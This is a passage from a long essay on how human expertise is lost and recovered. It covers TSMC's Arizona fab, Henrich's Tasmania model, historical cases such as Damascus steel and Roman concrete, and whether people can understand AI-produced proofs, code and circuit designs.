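### What still comes from Asia

The Arizona fab depends on a much larger industry in Taiwan. Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's operating chiefs, says the company can get anything it needs there within an hour. Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, has at least 189 chip companies, and TSMC runs 57 training and research programmes with 17 Taiwanese universities. Patel and colleagues report that most of TSMC's raw material suppliers have not yet opened plants in Arizona.

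One supplier that did open in Arizona caused a serious failure. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but there it buys gas from a plant owned by Linde. In 2025 an outage at that plant sent impure gas into the fab, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though the scrapped wafers may not explain the whole drop.

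Packaging is another gap. Advanced processors often combine several pieces of silicon, which a separate plant has to connect very precisely. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026. *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* quotes Kevin Zhang, a senior executive, saying the company aims to offer two of its main packaging methods there before 2029. Until then, chips that need TSMC's own advanced packaging have to be shipped out of Arizona.

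However, Intel already made chips near TSMC's Arizona site, and TSMC cites an estimate of more than 140,000 jobs in relevant occupations around Phoenix. At a ceremony in 2022, TSMC displayed machines from six suppliers, three American, two Dutch and one Japanese (TSMC, 2022). The United States had kept making much of the equipment even after it stopped making the most advanced chips.

### WaferTech and Rapidus

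TSMC's earlier attempt to make chips in America went worse. In 1996 it founded WaferTech in Camas, Washington, with three of its customers. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later called the venture a dream that had become a nightmare. Patel and colleagues report that nearly every cost exceeded the estimates and that the local managers got on badly with headquarters. TSMC sent a senior executive to fix the problems, and operations took four years to stabilize. Even then, profit margins on identical products were 20–25% lower than in Taiwan.

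WaferTech could learn from TSMC, just as the Arizona plant could, so access to living experts doesn't guarantee an easy transfer of expertise. Chang said that TSMC had prepared far better the second time. It had also become much richer and had customers who would pay extra for American chips.

The Japanese company Rapidus is attempting something harder. When it was founded in 2022, Japan's most advanced processor factories were more than a decade behind Taiwan's, and Rapidus planned to go straight to making 2 nm chips. It licensed technology from IBM and sent about 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York. IBM had made 2 nm chips in the laboratory, but it had given up its factories in 2015. Its researchers could teach Rapidus's engineers how to make the transistors, but they had no recent experience of mass-producing chips.

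In July 2025 Rapidus announced working prototype transistors from its new plant in Hokkaido and was then aiming for mass production in 2027. The prototypes show that a country can catch up quickly in the laboratory with the right teachers. But the more important test is whether Rapidus can achieve high yields, because that is where TSMC's experience gives it the greatest advantage.

### Knowledge that moved and knowledge that vanished

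The United States had lost the ability to make the most advanced chips, but the knowledge had moved to Taiwan, where tens of thousands of people used and improved it every day. Their employer was willing to bring some of it to Arizona. If people everywhere had handed chipmaking to AI, no one would have kept that knowledge, and much of what made the Arizona project succeed would have been unavailable.

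| What Arizona relied on | Who provided it | If no people anywhere made chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a working line | TSMC staff in Tainan | AI-run lines to watch, but no human trainers |
| Experienced staff to start the fab | More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers | No substitute |
| Builders who knew how to construct a fab | Mostly Taiwanese contractors | No substitute |
| A process that already worked | Over two years of production in Taiwan | Perhaps the AI's own records |
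| Chemicals, machines and spare parts | Firms in Asia, Europe and the United States | AI-run suppliers, if people still chose to use them |

The first three rows concern people, and no amount of money could hire them if they did not exist. AI systems might teach instead, but only if people could trust what the systems taught. The last two rows are less hopeless, since working fabs and their records would probably survive. But a society that wanted to stop using AI altogether would also have to relearn how to make the chemicals and machines, each of which has its own suppliers.

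Patel and colleagues think that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero "would take decades", but they show no calculation. They are considering a sudden loss of Taiwan's factories today, which many skilled people would survive. Rebuilding would presumably take longer if no experienced people were left anywhere.

People could begin with older kinds of chips rather than the most advanced ones. A waterworks can run on controllers whose chips are decades out of date, and such chips take far fewer steps to make and tolerate larger manufacturing errors. Making them first would restore some useful products early and give engineers a production line to learn on.

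Countries would not each have to reinvent chipmaking, because once one had trained a new generation of chipmakers, they could teach the others. Taiwan's own industry began with foreign teachers. In 1976 its Industrial Technology Research Institute licensed a process from the American company RCA and sent a few dozen engineers to the United States to learn it.

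## Techniques lost after premodern collapses

Governments paid to bring back Fogbank, submarine design and advanced chipmaking, and they knew what they were trying to recover. Premodern societies that lost a technique usually had no such programme, and people might not have known that their ancestors could do more. These premodern cases come closest to the pessimists' fear that a skill will die with its last practitioners and nobody will plan to recover it.

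### Lost boats in the Arctic and the Pacific

By the mid-nineteenth century, the Inughuit of north-west Greenland, also called the Polar Inuit, had no kayaks, no bows and none of the pronged fishing spears that other Inuit used. The usual explanation is that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make them. But the explorer John Ross found the Inughuit without boats in 1818, so the kayak must have disappeared before the epidemic. Wood was also very scarce there.

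In the early 1860s a small party of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island. They still had all three tools and taught the Inughuit to make and use them. Within a few years the Inughuit were hunting with the tools again. Nobody had written the techniques down, but the newcomers spoke a closely related language, hunted the same animals and settled among the Inughuit.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, retells an account from what is now Vanuatu that the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers published in 1912. The first people to reach the Torres Islands must have come in seaworthy canoes, but by Rivers's time their descendants had only bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands also lost the craft of canoe-making. Those on the largest island had gradually begun to regain it by the mid-nineteenth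 century, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and still unfit for longer voyages. Henrich concedes that Rivers's evidence is too thin to establish why any of this happened.

### Henrich's model

Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites, but none from about the last 3,000 years. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago and do not reappear.

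Henrich explains this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most learners end up worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In each generation the average skill, z̄, changes by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people who learn from one another. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how much the copies vary. The mathematical constant 0.577 comes from the distribution Henrich assumes for the copies.

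A larger population helps because its best member is likely to be further above the average. In the model the gap is β ln N. Learners who copy that person fall short by α − 0.577β on average, so skill improves only if the first quantity is larger than the second. The two are equal at a critical population of

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Skill declines when the number of learners is below N*. The table shows how N* depends on the difficulty of the skill, and what happens if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

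| Difficulty, α/β | Critical population, N* | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 620 | +1.87β | +0.48β |
| 8 | About 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | About 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill, out of about 4,000 people. Isolation could therefore have let easy skills keep improving while harder ones declined. He thinks the archaeological evidence fits this, because Tasmanian stone tools became finer over the same period in which bone tools disappeared.

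The model also suggests why a lost skill might stay lost even if people keep rediscovering it. Somebody in a small population might reinvent the fishing net, but imperfect copying would erode the skill again over later generations. A society rebuilding its expertise would therefore need enough learners to maintain a skill after someone rediscovers it. Even a large country might not have enough, because N counts only the people who learn that skill from one another. A few hundred specialists could be too few for a very difficult craft. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, a modelling paper, suggests that dividing knowledge between specialised guilds may let a culture accumulate more knowledge but also make that knowledge easier to lose.

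Records would help, though the model doesn't include them. If manuals and measurements made copying accurate enough to reduce α/β from 9 to 7, the critical population would fall from about 4,550 to 620. Contact with other groups can help too. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* simulated such groups and found that those that exchanged enough knowledge could avoid losing useful skills even when their numbers were low.

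### Whether Tasmania lost its skills

The Tasmanian evidence is much weaker than the equation makes it look. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the bone point is the only type of artefact archaeologists can show Tasmanians stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. This was easier than weaving baskets or building waterproof shelters, which Tasmanians still did when Europeans arrived. If a shortage of learners had destroyed the hardest skills first, Tasmanians should have stopped weaving baskets before they stopped making bone points.

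Other parts of the story are also in doubt. Henrich acknowledges a suggestion that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. He also calls Tasmanian boats crude, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy.

Tasmanians may also have given up some skills on purpose. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that their tools met their needs, and that people more often drop a skill because they change their technology or their way of getting food. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar or harsher climate on similar food, but had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. This makes it less likely that such tools were useless in Tasmania. But if Tasmanians didn't want them, their absence for thousands of years doesn't show whether people can recover a skill they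 miss.

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the model's assumptions. In many small societies children learn mostly from their parents, and in the researchers' simulations a larger population did not affect skill if children learned only from a parent or copied the majority. The model also does not allow for the possibility that learners could make up for having fewer experts by practising more. Read and Andersson, in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, add that the model works only if some people reach implausibly high levels of skill.

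In 2016 Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people need to copy the best only some of the time. If they do so in a proportion p of cases and otherwise copy their parents, the equation becomes

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical population is the same unless p is exactly zero. This answers the objection about parents well. The reply also cites laboratory experiments in which group size affected how much skill a group accumulated. It leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

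Comparisons between societies have not settled the matter. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two found the predicted link. Henrich and colleagues object that some of the negative studies used census counts when they should have counted everyone in contact with one another. Difficult skills plausibly need many learners, but Tasmania is poor evidence that lost skills cannot return.

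### Navigation in Hawaii

Hawaiians once sailed to and from Tahiti, roughly 4,000 kilometres away, without instruments. These voyages stopped centuries before Europeans reached Hawaii, and by the twentieth century no Hawaiian knew how to navigate them. In the 1970s the Polynesian Voyaging Society built a double-hulled canoe, the *Hōkūleʻa*, but had to look thousands of kilometres away in Micronesia for a navigator, Mau Piailug. On his home island of Satawal, people still found their way by stars, ocean swells and birds. In 1976 he guided the canoe to Tahiti in about a month.

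Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian, studied with Piailug and spent long hours in a planetarium learning how the stars move at different latitudes. In 1980 he navigated the *Hōkūleʻa* to Tahiti and back. Piailug initiated five Hawaiians as master navigators in 2007. He had agreed to teach outsiders partly because few young people on his own island were learning to navigate, so the Hawaiians might have found no teacher if they had begun a generation or two later.

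Thompson combined what he learned from Piailug with a star compass he designed himself. Nobody can tell how closely the resulting method resembles the old Hawaiian one, but sailors can test whether it gets them to Tahiti.

### Reading dead scripts

Egyptian priests carved the last dated hieroglyphic inscription in 394 CE. For about 1,400 years afterwards nobody could read the script, although anyone could see it on monuments. Many European scholars thought the signs were mystical symbols. In 1799 French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree in hieroglyphs, in a later Egyptian script and in Greek. Jean-François Champollion used it and other inscriptions to work out how the signs represented sounds, and announced his breakthrough in 1822. Knowing Coptic, the last form of the Egyptian language, helped him greatly. It had survived because Egyptian Christians still used it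 in church.

Linear B, which palace scribes in Greece and Crete used until about 1200 BCE, was harder to decipher because scholars had no bilingual text. Alice Kober found regular patterns in the word endings, and in 1952 the architect Michael Ventris worked out the signs' sounds and found that the language was an early form of Greek. Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many of these signs. For decades after Ventris's success, scholars could sound out many Linear A words but not understand them, because they knew no related language.

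Decipherers can test their ideas on texts they have not seen. In 1953 Carl Blegen tried Ventris's sound values on a newly cleaned tablet, and they spelled the word for "tripod" beside a picture of one. But being able to read a script does not bring back everything its users knew. Hieroglyphs mostly leave out vowels, so Egyptologists can read a sentence without knowing exactly how it sounded.

### Damascus steel

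Smiths in Persia, India and the Middle East once forged swords from small cakes of high-carbon steel melted in crucibles. Polishing and etching a blade brought out a wavy pattern, and Europeans called the material Damascus steel. Good patterned blades became rare in the eighteenth century, and smiths had probably stopped making them by the early nineteenth. Many blades and some travellers' descriptions of the steelmaking survived.

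European scientists tried to copy Damascus steel. Michael Faraday studied Indian steel in 1819 but wrongly attributed its qualities to traces of alumina and silica. The Russian metallurgist Pavel Anosov published his own method in 1841. In the 1980s, the Stanford University metallurgists Oleg Sherby and Jeffrey Wadsworth believed they had rediscovered the process, but John Verhoeven of Iowa State University argued that their steel lacked the internal structure of the old blades.

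By the 1990s, Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray were making blades that closely matched museum pieces in pattern and structure. The pattern depended on impurities such as vanadium, and a few thousandths of one percent could be enough. As the ingot solidified, these elements collected in particular layers. When the smith repeatedly heated and hammered the steel, hard particles of iron carbide formed along those layers and produced the visible bands.

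Verhoeven and Pendray suggested that the old smiths had depended on ore from certain parts of India. If that ore ran out, or traders began supplying ingots from elsewhere, a smith could repeat every step correctly and still get no pattern. Engineers had a similar problem with Fogbank when they unknowingly removed an impurity they needed. But the loss has other possible explanations. Guns had reduced the demand for fine swords, and cheaper European steel was replacing Indian steel. A matching blade doesn't prove that its maker used the original method, since different sequences of heating and hammering might produce the same structure.

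### Roman concrete

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that hardened under water, so they could build piers directly in the sea. They sometimes used ash from far away. *Vitruvian binders in Venice* (Dilaria, Ricci and colleagues, 2024) reports material from the volcanic fields near Naples in a Roman well-cistern that now lies under the Venice lagoon. Such building depended on trade and large public projects as well as a recipe, and builders in western Europe largely gave it up after the empire broke apart.

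Much of what builders needed to resume making Roman marine concrete survived. The architect Vitruvius had described the materials and proportions, the volcanic ash was still in the ground, and ruined piers still stood in the water. Engineers eventually found other ways to build in the sea, without knowing exactly what the Romans had done. While planning the Eddystone lighthouse in the 1750s, John Smeaton discovered that limestone containing clay made a mortar that hardened under water. In 1824, Joseph Aspdin patented Portland cement, the forerunner of the binder in most modern concrete.

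In 2004 John Oleson and other researchers remade Roman concrete by following Vitruvius's instructions. They cast a large block in the harbour at Brindisi, using ash from the Bay of Naples. It hardened, but no one can yet know whether it will last 2,000 years, as the old Roman piers have. Chemists now know part of the reason those piers lasted. In seawater, some of the lime and volcanic material slowly dissolved, and new minerals crystallised inside the concrete.

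Researchers still disagree about how Roman builders prepared their lime. Burning limestone produces quicklime, which reacts violently with water. Readers of Vitruvius have generally understood him to mean that builders should combine the quicklime with water before mixing it with volcanic ash. Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, proposed that builders had mixed quicklime directly into the mortar. Their evidence was white lumps of lime in a city wall at Privernum, near Rome. They suggested that water entering a crack would dissolve some of this lime, which would then recrystallise and seal the crack. They also added quicklime to a modern cement mix, and the mix healed cracks up to half a millimetre wide.

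Better evidence came from a house in Pompeii that workers were repairing when Vesuvius erupted in 79 CE. *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology* (Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes a dry pile of quicklime already mixed with volcanic ash. The mortar in the walls nearby had a similar composition. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, but the dry pile is more direct evidence than lumps in a finished wall because nobody had yet added water to it. It does not show that Vitruvius was wrong, since he was writing a century earlier and, as Live Science's *This has re-written our understanding of Roman concrete manufacture* notes, it is hard to tell how widespread the method was.

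In *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026) examined concrete from a latrine at Hadrian's villa and found no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing, or mixing with quicklime. Hot mixing can leave lumps of lime in concrete, but so can incomplete burning and partial slaking. All the lime had turned into calcite over almost two millennia, so the researchers could not tell whether it had started as quicklime or slaked lime. They attribute much of the concrete's strength to this change, which took centuries or longer. If they are right, some of the strength that seems to come from lost Roman skill is due to age.

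These hot-mixing studies all cover buildings on land, so they don't establish how the Romans made their harbour concrete. Admir Masic, who worked on the Privernum and Pompeii studies, says in MIT's *Pompeii offers insights into ancient Roman building technology* that he wants to apply parts of Roman concrete to modern construction, not copy it completely. Most engineers have even less reason to recover the exact method.

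### What made recovery quick

The length of the gap mattered less than what had survived it.

| Lost skill | Length of gap | What survived | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inughuit kayak-making | At least 40 years | Kayak makers on Baffin Island | A few years after they arrived |
| Hawaiian navigation | Several centuries | Navigators in Micronesia | Four years from Piailug's voyage to Thompson's |
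| Reading hieroglyphs | About 1,400 years | Inscriptions, a Greek translation, Coptic | 23 years after the Rosetta Stone's discovery |
| Reading Linear B | About 3,100 years | Tablets and later Greek | About 50 years after excavators found the main archive |
| Damascus steel | Over 150 years | Blades and partial descriptions | Close match by the 1990s; original method uncertain |
| Roman marine concrete | Over 1,000 years | Vitruvius, ruins, volcanic ash | Other materials from the 1750s; original method uncertain |

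Recovery was quickest where people elsewhere still practised the skill or a similar one, so learners could watch them and ask questions. Without teachers, people needed a reliable way to check their guesses. Decipherers could test theirs on thousands of words. Researchers studying an old sword or pier had a standard to match, but they could often explain how it was made in more than one way.

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than what survived. The Hawaiians had planetariums and modern maps, and Verhoeven had electron microscopes. Few people urgently needed a Damascus sword by 1850, so lack of interest partly explains why a good copy took so long.

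### Losses that left no trace

These cases are also subject to survivorship bias. Historians learn about a lost technique because somebody described it or an example survived, and the same evidence makes the technique easier to recover. If people lost 100 techniques, 20 of them left evidence, and later generations recovered 15 of those, historians would see a recovery rate of 75%. The true rate would be 15% if none of the other 80 were ever recovered.

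Evidence of some important techniques survived only by chance. In 1901 divers brought up parts of the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device with dozens of bronze gears that tracked the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. Archaeologists have found nothing as complex from the next thousand years. If the ship carrying it had reached port, somebody would probably have melted down the bronze eventually, and historians would have only a few vague references to such machines in ancient books. The heap of quicklime at Pompeii was even less likely to last. Vaserman and colleagues note that most ancient building sites leave only fragments, such as a kiln or some debris, whereas volcanic ash sealed this one during construction. Evidence of skills that involve only wood, fibre or gestures is even less likely to survive.

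The Roman concrete walls and piers that people admire are the ones that lasted. Roman builders presumably also made bad concrete that crumbled long ago, so comparing the best ancient work with ordinary modern work exaggerates how much skill later builders lost.

Some successful recoveries are also missing from the record. If a village lost its only potter and relearned pottery from its neighbours ten years later, archaeologists would probably never notice the gap. Reinventions that lasted only a generation or two would be just as hard to detect. We therefore cannot work out from the record what share of lost skills people recover, because it probably omits both the most complete losses and the quickest recoveries.

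## AI-designed systems that no human has ever understood

People who tried to recreate Damascus steel knew that smiths had once made it with a furnace and a hammer. Engineers who took over a power grid that AI had planned from the start would not know whether people could understand its layout, because nobody ever had. Pessimists can therefore argue that past recoveries are a poor guide, because people were only relearning what others had once known. Optimists can reply that physiologists have found out a great deal about the human liver, even though nobody designed it.

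How much it matters that no one understands a system depends on what people need to do with it. Using it takes the least knowledge. People took aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Repairing a system takes more knowledge, though a technician with plenty of spare parts can often swap them until the machine runs. People usually need to understand why a system works to adapt it to new conditions or build a different one. A society might therefore run an AI-designed power grid for years without understanding it, and struggle to keep it running only when demand changed or the spare parts ran out.

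### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

The best evidence on whether people can understand what AI produces comes from mathematics, where specialists have been trying to do so in public. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn several numbers into several others. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the function can be reversed near every point. The conjecture was that the function can then also be reversed as a whole, so no two inputs give the same output.

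On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a function of three variables that breaks this rule, and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to it. The determinant is always −2, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with a little algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day.

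The formula itself did not show why it worked. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), pointed out that roughly 1,300 coefficients had to cancel, although a typical polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He wrote that the cancellation looked like "a massive miracle". But other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and a day after the announcement Tao published a version of it that needs little specialist knowledge.

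The explanation starts from ordinary multiplication. If we multiply a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q, we get a cubic. Most cubics are a product of three different linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, so three pairs give the same answer:

(L₁, L₂L₃), (L₂, L₁L₃) and (L₃, L₁L₂)

This kind of multiplication therefore can't be reversed everywhere, but it can be reversed locally as long as L and Q have no root in common. If L and Q change very slightly, we can still tell which root of the new cubic came from L.

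The conjecture ruled out this behaviour, but the pairs (L, Q) have five coefficients and the counterexample has three variables. Tao imposes two conditions that cut the pairs down to a three-dimensional set. He proves by calculation that, for one special choice of condition, this set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen also partly explained the formula, by a different route. They explained which combinations of variables appear in it, but not their coefficients.

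People had most of an explanation within a day. This was an unusually favourable case, because the counterexample fits in three lines and many mathematicians wanted to understand it.

### Simplifying an AI's proof

A longer proof, about the 3SUM problem, took more work. The problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades nobody could reduce the exponent. Many researchers assumed nobody ever would, and used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

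An internal version of Claude found a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. It relies on a faster way to calculate selected entries in the product of two matrices. Existing fast methods calculate every entry, so Claude modified one from 1982 to skip any operation used only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) describe in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* how they then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen the algorithm. For example, their version can answer queries about single entries that aren't specified in advance.

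Six weeks later, people had understood the AI's result well enough to go beyond it. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reported that two other researchers had cut the explanation of the main subroutine from about 18 pages to seven, with slightly worse exponents. The paper also gave a different method for 3SUM that takes only about five pages and uses little more than careful adding and subtracting. This method works only for whole numbers and has a small chance of error, but the same idea led to faster algorithms for the related problem with five, seven or any larger odd number of numbers, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as open.

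Something similar happened in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which proposed a limit on how fast any computer could solve 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, accepting slower algorithms to make the argument clearer. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

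These examples count against the idea that AI's discoveries are beyond human understanding, but the people who explained them were among the world's leading specialists. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed. Many also had help from AI. Tao used a chatbot to check some of his calculations, and the researchers who wrote the seven-page version used swarms of AI agents. If a society had stopped training mathematicians 40 years earlier, it would have no one with this background, and it might not want to rely on the AI.

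### More results than readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing time. If two specialists needed two months to understand each result, understanding the whole release would take 124 person-years. There are enough mathematicians to do that once, but not every week.

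The manuscripts were also badly written. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says that most of them, and perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University, in an article quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. Gasarch still expects people to understand the proofs eventually and publish readable versions. Some of the difficulty is only poor exposition, since his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude to explain one proof more clearly and it did.

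OpenAI seems to accept that its output is unfinished. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it calls later manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them. A website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 results if they understood them. He also mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding to AI as well.

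Mathematicians chose to explain the results they found most interesting, so the successes above don't show how many of the 372 results people could explain. The backlog of unexplained results could also grow for decades. Later AI proofs will build on earlier ones, so someone who wants to understand the newest might have to work through a long chain of proofs that nobody has studied.

### Certainty without understanding

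People can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why. For example, the program Lean checks proofs written as computer code, one logical step at a time. A proof that passes is correct even if it looks confusing, so a proof checker also offers some protection against a dishonest teacher.

People still have to check that the code states the theorem they care about. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the faulty statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. A different mistake might make a hard theorem trivial to prove. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that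 didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

Reading a statement is much easier than reading a proof, but it can still take a lot of work. A Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take about 16 years of full-time work. Mathematicians don't need to read it, because they already understand Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s.

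Some AI enthusiasts want to put all of mathematics into Lean as a legacy for future generations. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathise but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Such a library would give a society trying to recover its expertise an excellent record of what is true, but it would be much less useful for learning how to find new proofs.

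### Programs whose authors have gone

Software engineers face the same problem with programs that AI has written. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer did most of the work with AI, backed by a team. The AI cost about $120,000, and the engineer thought the same job would once have taken a team a year or two.

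Nobody could have read that much code closely in that time. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for a careful review, one person would need about eight months to read Bun and a year to read GitHub's program. But both projects replaced programs that people already knew, and Sumner had created the original Bun.

In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory" of the program, meaning an understanding of how it relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how to change it sensibly. The code and its documentation express only part of this theory.

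Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. A second team wanted to extend it. They had the full code and plenty of documentation, and could ask the original authors for advice, but several of their proposals would have added clumsy patches instead of using facilities the compiler already had. The authors saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the authors' help, its original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

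Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought people could not fully rebuild the theory from documents, and that a new team should usually throw the code away and solve the problem from scratch. The difficulty may be worse with an AI-written program, since no person ever had the theory.

He probably overstated the case. Programmers regularly maintain old banking software written by people who retired long ago, though the work is slow and expensive. Markus Borg and colleagues tested something closer to the present question in *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, mostly professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then modified the result without AI. They took about as long, and their code was about as good, whether or not the first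 developer had used AI.

This result is encouraging, but the program was small and the first developers had supervised the assistant closely. People who leave more to AI may fare worse. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria, wrote in February 2026 about a team of students who could no longer make simple changes to their own product after seven or eight weeks. The students blamed messy code. Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is one anecdote about beginners, but it closely resembles what Naur described, and it happened while the whole team was still there.

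### Strange circuits

In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University used AI to design parts of wireless chips. Engineers normally assemble these parts from standard shapes, such as coils and straight lines of metal. The Princeton team trained a neural network to predict how any pattern of metal would affect radio waves, then had a computer search through huge numbers of patterns. The chosen designs looked like random blotches. Sengupta said "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

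The laws of electromagnetism that govern the chips are well known, and engineers can simulate any given pattern or build it and measure it. But they don't know why each blotch in the pattern is there. They could keep copying the chip indefinitely without knowing, but if they needed one for another frequency and had no AI, they would probably go back to designs made of coils and lines.

An older experiment shows that a strange design can also be hard to repair. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to configure a chip that could tell two musical tones apart. The circuit used surprisingly few components. Some had no apparent connection to the output, but the circuit stopped working properly when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well on a different area of the same chip, because the algorithm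 had exploited physical quirks of the area where it evolved. A technician could therefore have copied the design perfectly onto another chip of the same model and still had a faulty circuit, much like the engineers who made Fogbank without its impurity.

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later worked out much of how the circuit worked by disabling parts of it, varying its temperature and measuring its signals. The circuit had only about 100 components, whereas a modern processor has billions.

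### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a test of whether people can learn ideas that a machine found on its own. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside it that human players might not have.

Researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity for a good line of play with its activity for a worse one, and extracted patterns that distinguished the two. They discarded most of these patterns, keeping only those that were both teachable and new. To test whether a pattern was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it improved. A pattern counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

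Four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each had only a dozen or so puzzles in a round, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. There was no comparison group, so we can't rule out that the grandmasters were just getting used to the puzzles.

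The study suggests that expert players can pick up some machine-made ideas by watching, without verbal explanation. But Schut and colleagues had selected the ideas that were easiest to teach, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn. The grandmasters also had decades of training, and a beginner would probably have seen only odd moves.

### Studying the design or replacing it

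People who inherit an AI design they don't understand have two main options. They can study it as scientists study nature or replace it with something simpler.

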